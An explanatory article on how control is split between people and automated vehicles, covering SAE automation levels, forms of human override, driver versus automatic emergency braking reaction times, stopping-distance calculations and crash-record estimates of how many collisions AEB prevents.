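# Who controls an automated vehicle: which decisions machines should make and where people must be able to override them

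## What does it mean to divide control between a person and a vehicle?

Most new cars can brake by themselves, many can also steer and keep their distance on a motorway, and driverless taxis and shuttles carry passengers. A person's command can conflict with the machine's in any of these vehicles, so designers and regulators have to decide beforehand which command the brakes and steering will follow.

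The most familiar conflict involves automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not done enough to avoid it. Pedestrian AEB also responds to people on foot and, in many cars, to cyclists. In FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, Jonathan Morrison, head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says AEB is now standard on almost all light vehicles. If such a car brakes hard for something its driver believes is harmless, such as a shadow on the road, should the system or the driver control the brakes?

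Owners and manufacturers already disagree about such cases. The regulator, NHTSA, counted 1,294 complaints of needless emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords, 31 of them involving an alleged crash and 50 an alleged injury. Honda suggested that some of these customers had not fully understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that the dealer could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records the same dispute over the Honda Insight and Passport, with reports on 475 of an estimated 295,125 vehicles, or about one in 620.

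Complaints don't show whether the driver or the machine was right, because they record what drivers believed they saw, and a driver whose car braked for a cyclist she had missed has little reason to write to a regulator. Sometimes, though, the machine is clearly wrong. In late 2026 Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks after finding that their radar software lost its settings, as Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports. The software reverted to a default that placed the radar too far to the left, so it could treat a slow or stationary object in the next lane as an obstacle ahead. Emergency braking when there is no real danger of collision is a false activation, often called phantom braking, and it can itself cause harm. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports about Daimler trucks, 24 of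 them involving a crash and one a death. Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce speed by only five miles per hour.

An incident on a European motorway shows why neither the driver nor the vehicle can always have final control. Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a car that braked to a standstill for no visible reason as it approached a tunnel in the inside lane. The newly licensed driver behind was keeping a normal distance, and that car's own automatic emergency braking and driver assistance prevented a collision. The first car's stop was presumably caused by a false activation, according to the report. If so, a rule that always favoured the driver would have helped in the first car but might have caused a crash in the second.

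### Who is driving, and who is the fallback

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts briefly and then leaves the driver to carry on, while other systems work continuously. Driver assistance helps with braking, steering or speed while a human driver remains responsible. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions.

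*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary for these systems and sorts them into six levels. The levels depend mainly on who drives while the system is on and who is the fallback, meaning whoever must act when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for.

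| SAE level | Who drives while the system is on | Who is the fallback | What happens if a person asks to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | The driver is already driving |
| 1 and 2 | The driver, with continuous help on steering, speed or both | The driver | The system lets go at once |
| 3 | The automated driving system, in set conditions | A person who must be ready to drive | The system lets go at once |
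| 4 | The automated driving system, in set conditions | The automated driving system | The system may delay, or the vehicle may have no driving controls |
| 5 | The automated driving system, wherever a typical driver could manage | The automated driving system | The same as at Level 4 |

A Level 3 vehicle signals a person to resume driving with a takeover request, then keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 or 5 vehicle must be able to operate without anyone taking over. When it cannot or should not continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop safely, which may mean pulling onto the shoulder or, in a worse case, stopping in its lane.

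Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not count towards a car's level of automation, because it intervenes only momentarily. A car with excellent AEB and no other automation is therefore at Level 0, and the person at the wheel is still the driver even while the car brakes against her wishes. The distinction also matters when owners report a fault, because AEB and driver assistance can both cause sudden braking. NHTSA opened an investigation of Teslas in February 2022, after 314 complaints of unexpected braking while the company's driver assistance features were in use. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour at highway speed. In those cars, AEB runs whether or not driver assistance is on, and it gives audible and visible collision warnings when it intervenes. An unexplained slowdown without those warnings would suggest that the cause was driver assistance, which the driver can disengage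 at once.

SAE International discourages using the word "control" to describe how driving is divided between a person and a vehicle, because saying that a driver has no control may wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the vehicle. Doing the driving is separate from having the power to change what the vehicle does, and a designer can give the two to different parties. A passenger in a driverless taxi does none of the driving but may still have the authority to stop the car, while a driver who is steering may be unable to prevent emergency braking.

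A designer can also mix two commands. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review systems in which the person and the machine act on the vehicle together. The simplest version is a weighted average:

u_s = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

Here u_h is the driver's input, u_c is the machine's, and u_s is what the vehicle receives. The driver's share of control is λ, which ranges from 0, where the machine alone steers, to 1, where the driver alone does. If the driver's input is ten degrees to the left, the machine's is zero, and λ is 0.7, the wheels turn seven degrees to the left.

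This works well enough while the driver and the machine are aiming for roughly the same path. But if an obstacle lies straight ahead, the driver steers ten degrees left to avoid it, the machine steers ten degrees right, and λ is 0.5, the average is zero and the car hits the obstacle. When the two conflict, the weight has to move towards one side. Wang and colleagues describe some designs in which a person adjusts the weight and others in which the system adjusts it according to the driver's state. Whoever sets λ, or wrote the rule for setting it, then has much of the authority. The alternative is traded control, in which one party has full authority at a time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study of overtaking on a two-lane road, compares shared steering with a traded version in which authority passes to the driver whenever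 they apply force to the steering wheel.

### How much time each decision allows

Whether a person can usefully intervene depends a good deal on how long the decision can wait. The usual way of sorting driving decisions goes back to J. A. Michon's 1985 work, which *Modeling Driver Behavior* (Salvucci, 2006) summarises as a division into strategic, tactical and operational processes.

Strategic decisions are about whether to make a trip, when to leave, where to go and which route to take. There are usually minutes or more in which to make them. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that people keep these decisions even in highly automated vehicles, either by choosing directly or by setting the objectives that the automation pursues. For example, software may plan the routes and timing for a fleet of driverless taxis, but the operator sets its objectives.

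Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres such as overtaking, changing lanes or picking a speed, and they allow seconds for a response. A driver who is watching the road can veto a lane change before it begins. Operational decisions are the small steering and braking corrections that keep a car in its lane, along with the reaction to a sudden obstacle. They can allow only fractions of a second, and emergency braking may be largely over before the driver can judge it. The case for letting a machine act first is strongest for operational decisions, though how strong depends on how much sooner a machine brakes than a person does.

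The three groups are less distinct in traffic than in theory. In an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A remote member of staff looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle may have had very little time to decide to brake, but once it had stopped, the decision to drive on could wait for a person. This extra time is the main attraction of the minimal risk manoeuvre. The drawback is that stopping can cause problems for the vehicles behind, as it did in the incident at the tunnel.

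### Four forms of override, and who may hold them

An override is a human action that cancels, replaces or stops what the machine is doing. Its four forms differ in how much they require of the person and how much of the machine's help they remove.

Cancelling an action is the mildest form of override. It ends that action but leaves the system running. For example, many cars let the driver end emergency braking by pressing the accelerator, and the remote employee cancels a stop when they clear the vehicle to drive past the bag.

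Taking over the driving is far more demanding because the person then has to steer, brake and watch the traffic. This requires working controls, the skill to use them and a fair idea of what is happening around the vehicle.

Two different controls let a person stop the vehicle without any driving skill. An emergency stop halts the vehicle at once, whatever the automated driving system had planned. A passenger stop request tells the system to stop but lets it choose where and how hard. The difference could matter a great deal to someone who smells smoke in a tunnel. A control's label doesn't reliably show which kind it is. SAE International describes passengers pulling an "emergency stop lever" in a vehicle without driving controls, after which the automated driving system either drives to a safe place, such as the shoulder, or stops in its path. That lever is a passenger stop request, because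 the system chooses where to stop.

Switching a system off prevents everything it would have done later, good or bad. Infostart reports that VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers, recommends doing this in risky situations such as crowded, chaotic traffic or sudden merging. VERN accepts that AEB responds correctly in a technical sense, but objects that it brakes with full force where an experienced driver would have slowed gently. That may be true of many experienced drivers, but the advice requires them to predict that the system will do more harm than good over the next stretch of road. If the second driver at the tunnel had followed it, that driver would have had only their own braking to keep the two cars from colliding.

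The driver of an ordinary car is the person most likely to have all four forms of control, although manufacturers and regulators may restrict the first and last. Passengers in a driverless vehicle usually have at most a way to stop it. A Level 4 vehicle with a steering wheel is an exception, because a passenger in the driver's seat may ask to drive.

A safety operator is a trained person on board who watches an automated vehicle and can stop it or take control. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses the similar term "in-vehicle fallback test driver". Having a safety operator on board does not change the vehicle's level of automation. A prototype that its makers intend to be Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even if it has a safety operator, so the label does not guarantee that the vehicle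 can yet operate without one.

Remote staff may be able to assist a vehicle or drive it. In remote assistance, they send the vehicle advice or permission, such as a new path around roadworks, while it keeps doing the driving. In remote driving, a person who is not in the vehicle steers and brakes it, and SAE International gives that person authority to overrule the automated driving system. Both depend on a working connection, but remote driving needs one good enough for second-by-second steering.

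Police officers and firefighters may have legal authority over everyone on the road but no control inside an automated vehicle. SAE International gives the example of an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign. It treats the announcement as a condition for the automated driving system to sense, not as remote driving. A human driver would be expected to understand the announcement, but it affects a driverless vehicle only if the system recognises it or the officer has another way to reach the vehicle or its operator.

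### When the machine overrules the person

Vehicles also have some authority over drivers. The clearest example is AEB, which brakes when the driver has chosen not to or has failed to. Automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4 will not engage outside the conditions their makers set. Some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising. A Level 3 vehicle may come to a controlled stop in its lane if nobody responds to the takeover request.

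At Level 4, the vehicle may delay handing over control when a person asks to drive. In one example from SAE International, a car in a tight curve may return the steering gradually, as the person's movements of the wheel show that he or she is fully engaged again. In another, a car in a fast convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy first, because a human driver may be unable to keep such gaps safely. Designers may even rule out human driving during a failure to reduce the risk of a crash. This is sensible when the person would make matters worse, but it becomes dangerous if the system has misdiagnosed the failure.

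The same standard requires a Level 3 system to give up control immediately, because the vehicle may have a fault that a person can feel but the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. This possibility limits the argument for delay.

Having an override doesn't mean a person will use it. The SAE levels describe the role a manufacturer intends for a person, and no existing test measures a vehicle's level from its behaviour. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the fallback in SAE's terms. An engineer can inspect a vehicle to check that the driver is able to override it, but showing that the driver will do so in time requires evidence of how people behave. There is some reason to doubt that drivers will. Wang and colleagues cite research in which supervising drivers grew bored, distracted or too trusting, and in which reaction times lengthened as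 the level of automation rose.

Researchers measure the delay in two ways. Reaction time runs from the appearance of a hazard to the start of braking or steering. Takeover time runs from a takeover request to the person's first deliberate steering or braking. Either delay must be shorter than the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if neither the vehicle nor the obstacle changes speed or direction. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres each second, so an obstacle 28 metres ahead is two seconds away. The driver must act well before then because braking takes distance. A driver with a takeover time of three seconds would hit the obstacle even if the override worked perfectly.

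## How much sooner can a machine brake than a person?

At 50 kilometres per hour, each tenth of a second of delay adds about 1.4 metres to a car's stopping distance. An automated system monitors the road continuously and doesn't have to move a foot to the brake pedal, so it should be able to brake sooner than a driver. How much sooner depends heavily on what the driver expected and how long the system delays braking.

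### What happens before a driver brakes

Green's *Driver Reaction Time* splits the delay before a car brakes into mental processing, movement and the response of the car. During mental processing, the driver senses a shape in the road, recognises it as a person, works out that the car is heading towards that person, and chooses between braking and steering. The driver then has to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake pedal and press it. In an emergency, the brakes then take about 0.3 seconds to engage, and recent data suggest they may take longer.

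Green's estimates come from his 2000 review of experiments. They assume daylight and good visibility and leave out the time the brakes need to engage.

| Hazard | Typical case | Perceiving and deciding | Moving the foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | The driver knows that braking will probably be necessary | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Unexpected | The brake lights of the car ahead come on | Just over 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.25 s |
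| Surprising | A pedestrian or car crosses from the side | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |

Most of the delay before a driver brakes is mental, so a machine that only eliminated the foot movement would save little time. A surprised driver takes about twice as long to start braking as one who was ready to brake. Using a phone or in-car display adds 0.3 seconds to a second or more. Drivers start steering 0.15 to 0.3 seconds sooner than they start braking, because their hands are usually already on the wheel.

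Green now objects to how people use these numbers. Crash investigators often apply 1.5 seconds to every case, but he warns that no standard value can exist. A reaction time also means little without the braking that follows it, because drivers often trade faster reactions against harder braking and may never brake as hard as the car can. He regards a slow reaction as a symptom that needs explaining. The pedestrian may have been hard to see, or the driver may have hesitated because people who step out in front of traffic usually stop.

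### Why urgency changes the reaction time

Fixed numbers also miss how much faster people respond when a hazard is urgent. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, studied recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. They measured urgency by looming, which is the growth of the vehicle ahead in the driver's field of view. If θ is the angle that the vehicle fills and θ̇ is the rate at which the angle grows, their measure is

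τ⁻¹ = θ̇/θ

At steady speeds this is roughly one divided by the time to collision, so a value of 0.2 per second means impact is about five seconds away.

In 142 of the events, the driver looked back at the road only after looming had passed 0.2 per second. Drivers began braking within a second in 141 of these, and after 0.42 seconds on average. In another 122 events, the driver was already watching the road when looming reached that level, and braking times varied much more. About two-thirds of these drivers braked within the following second, 16% had started earlier and 18% took longer.

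The average of 0.42 seconds is compatible with Green's 1.5 because the two are timed from different moments. When the car ahead slows gently, its brake lights may come on well before the gap visibly closes. A driver who responds promptly to the closing gap will then seem slow if timing starts at the brake lights. Markkula and colleagues therefore argue that emergency braking is usually a fast response to strong cues that come late. They discuss a possible bias in their data, which include only crashes and near-crashes and so leave out drivers who reacted early enough to avoid both.

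*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) accounts for the effect of urgency with a simulated driver who acts once evidence of a conflict reaches a threshold. Evidence builds faster when a conflict escalates faster, so the response comes sooner. The paper also describes how to choose the moment from which response time is measured, using a model called NIEON that was developed by researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo. NIEON stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, and its response time is measured from the first surprise, when events depart from what the driver expected. Suppose a car approaches on a side road. A driver on the main road may see it for several seconds and reasonably assume that it will give way, so there is nothing to react to until it fails to slow down.

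A fair comparison between a person and a machine therefore needs the same hazard, developing at the same rate and timed from the same starting point. It also has to specify whether the person was watching the road. Markkula and colleagues set aside 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of impact or closest approach. Those drivers had no reaction time to measure, and any system that detected the hazard would have braked before them.

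### How long a machine takes

Machines have delays of their own. For the computer in a driverless vehicle, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, add up three of them:

t_reaction = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble

Here t_sensor is the wait for the next sensor reading, t_module is the computing time, and t_bubble is the time that data spend queuing behind earlier work. A camera that takes 30 images a second can add up to 33 milliseconds before any computing starts, and a laser scanner that takes ten readings a second can add up to 100. In Baidu Apollo, a widely used driverless system, processing took 74 milliseconds on average and 203 in the worst case. It took longer in dense traffic, where other road users are closer. The software may also need many images before it detects a change, and these processing times don't include that delay.

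*(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a response time of 277 milliseconds for a student team's driverless racing car, against 600 to 700 milliseconds for typical human drivers. The paper calls the comparison difficult, partly because racing drivers can anticipate events from their experience of the track. A course marked by cones is also much easier to interpret than a city street. On public roads the occasional slow response matters more than the average. Liu and colleagues cite reports on commercial driverless vehicles with an average delay of 164 milliseconds but a worst case of 740, which is about the response time of a driver who expects to brake.

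The brakes then have to build up force. According to WardsAuto's *Bosch Rolling Out Vacuum-Free iBooster*, an electric brake booster from the supplier Bosch reaches full pressure in 120 milliseconds, three times faster than previous systems. The data sheet for Bosch's *Integrated power brake* lists up to 150 milliseconds to lock the wheels. *Emergency braking in two blinks of an eye*, a 2017 Bosch press release, gives 190 milliseconds from detecting an imminent collision to initiating full braking. These are Bosch's figures for its own products. More importantly, the 190 milliseconds don't include the time the sensors need to detect the danger, and detection is often the hardest part.

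*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) also includes detection time in its simulation of crashes at junctions. It allows 200 milliseconds for the sensors to detect and classify another vehicle and 120 milliseconds for the brakes to respond. Deceleration then rises to 9 m/s² over another 200 milliseconds, so braking begins after about 0.3 seconds and reaches full force after about 0.5. The 200 milliseconds for detection came from expert discussions, not measurements.

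Complete production cars have been considerably slower to brake. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, hired ten cars made between 2019 and 2022 and drove them at 20 and 30 mph towards a pedestrian dummy that emerged from behind a fence. He started the clock when half the dummy was visible and stopped it at full braking. The median over 195 tests was 1.17 seconds. The fastest tenth took 0.88 seconds or less, and the slowest tenth took 1.50 or more. Cars with radar and a camera showed no clear advantage over cars with a camera alone.

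### A pedestrian 25 metres ahead

The effect of a delay on stopping distance follows from a short formula:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to slow, and the second is the distance it needs to brake to a stop.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, stops about 12 metres after the brakes are applied, whether by a person or a machine. If the person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the machine takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels 21 metres before the person brakes and four metres before the machine does. The total stopping distance is therefore about 33 metres for the person and 16 for the machine.

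If a pedestrian is standing 25 metres ahead, the machine stops with almost nine metres to spare. The person has only about four metres left to brake after reacting and, even braking hard, hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h, four-fifths of the original speed. The impact speed is the square root of v² − 2as, where s is the distance left for braking. It is so high because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

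The result depends heavily on the assumed reaction times. Anyone who starts full braking within 0.93 seconds will stop in time, so a driver who expects to brake and reacts in 0.7 seconds avoids the pedestrian. Markkula and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can respond to even highly unexpected events in a second or less if the situation is urgent enough. A driver who takes one second hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h instead of 40.

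The machine's 0.3 seconds is also optimistic. Taylor measured a median of 1.17 seconds to full braking, with slight slowing during that time, which means the car would hit the pedestrian at just under 20 km/h. On the same basis, the surprised driver would take 1.8 seconds to reach full braking (1.5 seconds to react plus Green's 0.3 seconds for the brakes to engage) and hit the pedestrian at about 45 km/h. The machine's lead is then about 0.6 seconds, or nine metres of travel, half the lead in the original example. An attentive driver who reacts in one second would be only about a tenth of a second behind the median car, if they brake as hard. The machine's advantage over a distracted driver is much larger.

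Regulators have not required the performance in the example either. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which sets conditions for approving AEB in cars and vans, originally allowed a car travelling at 50 km/h to hit a crossing pedestrian dummy at up to 35 km/h. Cars had to avoid the dummy only when travelling at 30 km/h or less. These limits applied on dry roads in good light.

### How AEB decides when to brake

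Some of the delay that Taylor measured may have been deliberate. AEB first detects an object with radar, cameras or both, and its software classifies the object, such as a vehicle or a pedestrian. It then tracks the object to estimate its position, speed and direction, and predicts whether its path will cross the car's. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes a calculation for the warning stage based on the distance to the object and how fast the gap is closing.

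If a collision seems likely, the system usually warns the driver before it brakes hard. Bosch's *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions* describes a sound or light, then a short jerk of the brakes, then partial braking that gives the driver more time. The system adds pressure if the driver brakes too gently, and it can brake fully if the driver does nothing and a crash has become unavoidable.

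For a collision with another car, the United Nations rule requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, if the system can anticipate the collision that early. For a pedestrian, the rule allows the warning to come as late as the start of braking. Green's estimate of the time drivers take to react to an unexpected signal is longer than 0.8 seconds, so many drivers will probably not have reached the brake pedal when the car starts to brake.

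The system that Zimmermann and colleagues simulated brakes fully only when the predicted collision is no more than 1.25 seconds away and the car has reached the last point at which braking could prevent it. The driver must also have run out of time to steer around the other vehicle. The engineers made the system wait this long to reduce false activations. If the driver is accelerating at more than 1 m/s², the system does not brake at all.

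Each moment a car waits before braking for a pedestrian makes its prediction of what the pedestrian will do more reliable. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 50 km/h, and someone walking at 5 km/h will reach the middle of its path just as it arrives. When the car is 25 metres away, the pedestrian is still about 1.6 metres outside its path, and may be about to cross or may be walking up to the kerb to wait. Most people in that position stop, so a car that braked hard for all of them would brake unnecessarily many times a day in a busy street. Even when the car is only 12 metres away and must brake at once, the pedestrian is still about 30 centimetres outside its path, so the system always has to brake on a prediction.

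Needless braking can endanger the vehicles behind, as the incident at the tunnel showed. It can also lead drivers to switch the system off, and the introduction to the United Nations rule warns against false braking frequent enough to encourage this. The rule requires manufacturers to avoid automatic braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. A system that brakes slightly later but stays on may well prevent more crashes than a quicker one that its owner has disabled.

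### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Both of these moments follow from simple mechanics. A car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At speed v it covers that distance in v/(2a) seconds, so if the obstacle is stationary, braking has to begin when the time to collision is at least

t_brake = v/(2a)

To steer around the obstacle, the car has to move sideways by some distance y. With a constant sideways acceleration a_y, it moves ½·a_y·t² in t seconds. Setting this equal to y gives

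t_steer = √(2y/a_y)

Speed appears in the first formula but not in the second. A faster car needs more time to stop, while the time it needs to move two metres sideways stays the same. With a = 8 m/s², y = 2 metres and a_y = 5 m/s², the results are:

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.52 s (4 m) | 0.89 s (7 m) |
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s (12 m) | 0.89 s (12 m) |
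| 80 km/h | 1.39 s (31 m) | 0.89 s (20 m) |
| 110 km/h | 1.91 s (58 m) | 0.89 s (27 m) |

At about 51 km/h, the last moment to avoid a collision by braking is also the last moment to avoid it by steering. At lower speeds, a car can still stop after it is too late to steer, so a system can wait to brake until the driver can no longer swerve. At higher speeds, there is a period when the car can no longer stop in time but the driver could still swerve. At 80 km/h, this period lasts half a second.

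AEB designers have to choose when in that half second the system should brake. If it brakes at the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, it will sometimes interrupt a driver who was about to steer calmly around the obstacle. If it waits until steering around the obstacle is impossible, it can no longer prevent the collision. A car at 80 km/h that starts braking 0.89 seconds before impact still hits a stationary obstacle at about 48 km/h, which is much less severe than an impact at full speed but still a serious crash.

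These idealised formulas assume full braking and full sideways acceleration from the first instant, an obstacle that stays still, and an empty space beside it. A real car also has to straighten up after the swerve, and its tyres can't deliver maximum braking and maximum steering at the same time. A person has to start reacting well before either limit. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a driver at 50 km/h must notice the hazard about 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. Rain makes both limits earlier. If the wet road allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the last moment to brake at 50 km/h moves from 0.87 to 1.39 seconds before impact.

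Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 925 real crashes at German junctions in which a car had struck the side of another car or a bicycle, this time giving the striking car AEB with one radar and one camera. The system prevented 36.4% of the crashes. In 14.5% of cases, it failed mainly because it waited to brake until the driver could no longer steer clear. In another 27.7%, it failed mainly because the software assumed a slippery road had more grip than it did, and so braked too late. When the researchers let the system brake while the driver could still steer clear and gave it the road's true grip, it prevented 62.3% of the crashes.

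They made both changes at once, so the improvement isn't due to earlier braking alone. A larger limitation is that the simulation included only real crashes. It left out the occasions when the other road user stopped or the driver steered away, and when early braking would have been a false activation. It therefore measures the harm done by waiting to brake, but not the false activations that waiting prevents.

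Braking gently at first is a possible compromise. The same engineers tested partial braking at 4 m/s², triggered by radio messages in which vehicles report their position and speed. When this braking could start up to two seconds before impact, it prevented 74.4% of the crashes by itself and 88.3% combined with ordinary AEB. With a limit of 1.25 seconds, partial braking alone prevented only 41.0%. These figures are an upper limit for now, because they assume that every vehicle has a working radio and that no message is lost. Braking earlier also requires predicting further ahead. With the two-second limit, the system failed most often because one of the vehicles had changed direction.

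A machine can therefore brake sooner than a surprised driver once it has correctly recognised a hazard and the moment to act has come. At town speeds, a few tenths of a second can decide whether a pedestrian is hit. But this advantage depends on the machine recognising the hazard, and only crash records and testing can show how reliably it does so. In 12 of Taylor's 207 valid tests, the car did not brake for the dummy at all. All 12 failures came from two of the ten cars, and he suggests that something like poor calibration after a windscreen replacement may have affected them. He tested only in dry daylight, whereas 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, according to NHTSA. Recognition can fail in driverless systems too, as it did before a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. If a driver relies on AEB and it fails to recognise a pedestrian 25 metres ahead,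 the car reaches the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h, faster than if a surprised driver had braked late.

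## How many crashes does automatic emergency braking prevent?

The best evidence of how many crashes AEB prevents comes from comparing the crash records of cars with and without it. In US data covering 98 million vehicles, cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. Pedestrian AEB had a much smaller effect, reducing injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by about 8.5%. A track test such as Taylor's shows whether a car brakes for a dummy on a dry day, but the number of crashes prevented also depends on which hazards drivers meet and what they would have done without the system.

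### Counting crashes that did not happen

Both figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and eleven carmakers pool their data. Nine of the carmakers, which together make more than 80% of US sales, listed the systems they had built into each vehicle from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, which runs the partnership as an independent third party, then looked for those vehicles in police crash reports from 16 states. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports that the search found 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes between 2016 and 2023.

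Police reports record crashes but not how much driving each car did. If cars with AEB have fewer crashes, that could be because they spend less time on the road. To account for this, PARTS uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much time a group of cars spent in traffic from a second type of crash, called the control crash, that the system cannot affect. For AEB, PARTS chose crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, since a car's own AEB cannot stop the vehicle following it.

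Here is an invented example:

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind (control) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Cars without AEB | 900 | 1,500 | 0.60 |

Effectiveness is one minus the first ratio divided by the second:

1 − 0.30/0.60 = 50%

Cars with AEB had half as many crashes, after adjusting for time spent in traffic. The unadjusted difference was two-thirds, 300 crashes compared with 900. But other vehicles also hit the AEB cars from behind only two-thirds as often, so the AEB cars had presumably spent less time in traffic.

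The method assumes that AEB doesn't affect the number of control crashes, but a car that brakes hard and needlessly may cause the vehicle behind to run into it. Suppose that AEB caused 91 of the 1,000 control crashes in the table. Without them, the first ratio would be 0.33 and the effectiveness 45%, so the method would have overstated the benefit and failed to count those 91 crashes as harm caused by the system. PARTS cites a separate comparison based on the actual mileage of individual vehicles, which supports its choice of control crash and makes a large error of this kind less likely, though a small one is still possible.

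PARTS calculates the ratio with logistic regression, which can adjust for differences between the two groups such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather, light, the speed limit and the type of vehicle. It can't adjust for things the police don't record, such as how cautious a driver is. When AEB was an optional extra on many cars, cautious drivers may have been more likely to buy it, and they hit fewer vehicles anyway. The control crash doesn't correct for this, because caution does much less to stop other people driving into you.

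So many new cars have AEB that hardly any without it are left for comparison. PARTS therefore measured how the crash record of cars without AEB changed between model years 2015 and 2019, assumed that the trend continued, and subtracted it from the results for later cars. The calculation includes no cars without AEB from 2020 or later, so the estimates for the newest systems depend on this assumption being roughly right.

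### Crashes with the vehicle ahead

The table gives the reductions PARTS estimated, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A narrow interval means chance is unlikely to have shifted the result much, but a poor choice of control crashes or a missing variable could still bias it.

| Worst injury in the crash | AEB: hitting the vehicle ahead | Pedestrian AEB: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist |
|---|---|---|
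| Any, including none | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | No estimate |
| Possible injury or worse | No estimate | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

The first figure is based on 115,223 crashes in which a car with AEB hit the vehicle ahead. If AEB cut such crashes by 49.1%, the same cars would have had about 226,000 of them without it, so AEB prevented roughly 111,000 crashes among these cars.

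The 49.1% reduction applies only to crashes in which a vehicle hits the one ahead. The analysis included about 583,000 vehicles that had crashed this way, out of 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles. AEB may help in some of the other crashes, but the 49.1% doesn't mean that it halves crashes overall. Insurance claims, which cover every kind of crash, show smaller effects. PARTS cites work by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group that insurers fund, in which some driver assistance features reduced claims for injuries to other people by up to 24%. That figure is the upper end of a range across several technologies, not a separate estimate for AEB.

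Nearly 90% of the crashes in the "moderate injury or worse" group involved what the police recorded as a suspected minor injury, and PARTS estimates a 57.0% reduction for those crashes alone. The police judged severity at the roadside, without hospital records.

For serious injuries and deaths, the reduction falls to 41.8%, even though AEB slows the car in crashes it can't prevent. PARTS suggests that the most severe rear-end crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB was not built to handle. These crashes make up less than 1% of the total. When the analysts tried to estimate the effect on deaths separately, there were too few cases and the model became unstable. The 41.8% therefore mostly reflects serious injuries and is not a reliable estimate of the share of deaths that AEB prevents.

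Newer systems seem to work better. PARTS estimated in its detailed results that AEB prevented 45.5% of all front-to-rear crashes for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% for 2021 to 2023, while the summary of the same report gives 44% and 53%. The first pair of figures implies about 11% fewer crashes with the newest systems than with the oldest, and the second about 16% fewer. For crashes with at least a moderate injury, the estimate rose from 49.1% to 58.5%, but there were fewer of these crashes, so chance is a more plausible explanation for the rise. All these comparisons depend on the assumed trend for cars without AEB.

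### Did the warning or the brakes prevent the crash?

The carmakers' records show which systems each car left the factory with, but not whether the driver had switched AEB off or whether it activated before a crash. The measured reduction therefore tends to understate how well AEB works when it is on. If 5% of the AEB cars had it switched off, for example, a measured reduction of 49.1% would imply about 51.7% in the others. For a regulator deciding whether to require AEB, the lower number is arguably the right one, because it includes drivers who turn the system off and any who pay less attention because they have it.

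The study has a more serious limitation for judging how much authority the machine should have, because every AEB car in it also had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but leaves the braking to them. In some of the crashes that the AEB cars avoided, the driver must have heard the warning and braked in time, so the system prevented the crash without overriding the driver. PARTS could not separate the two effects because too few of the newer models had only a warning.

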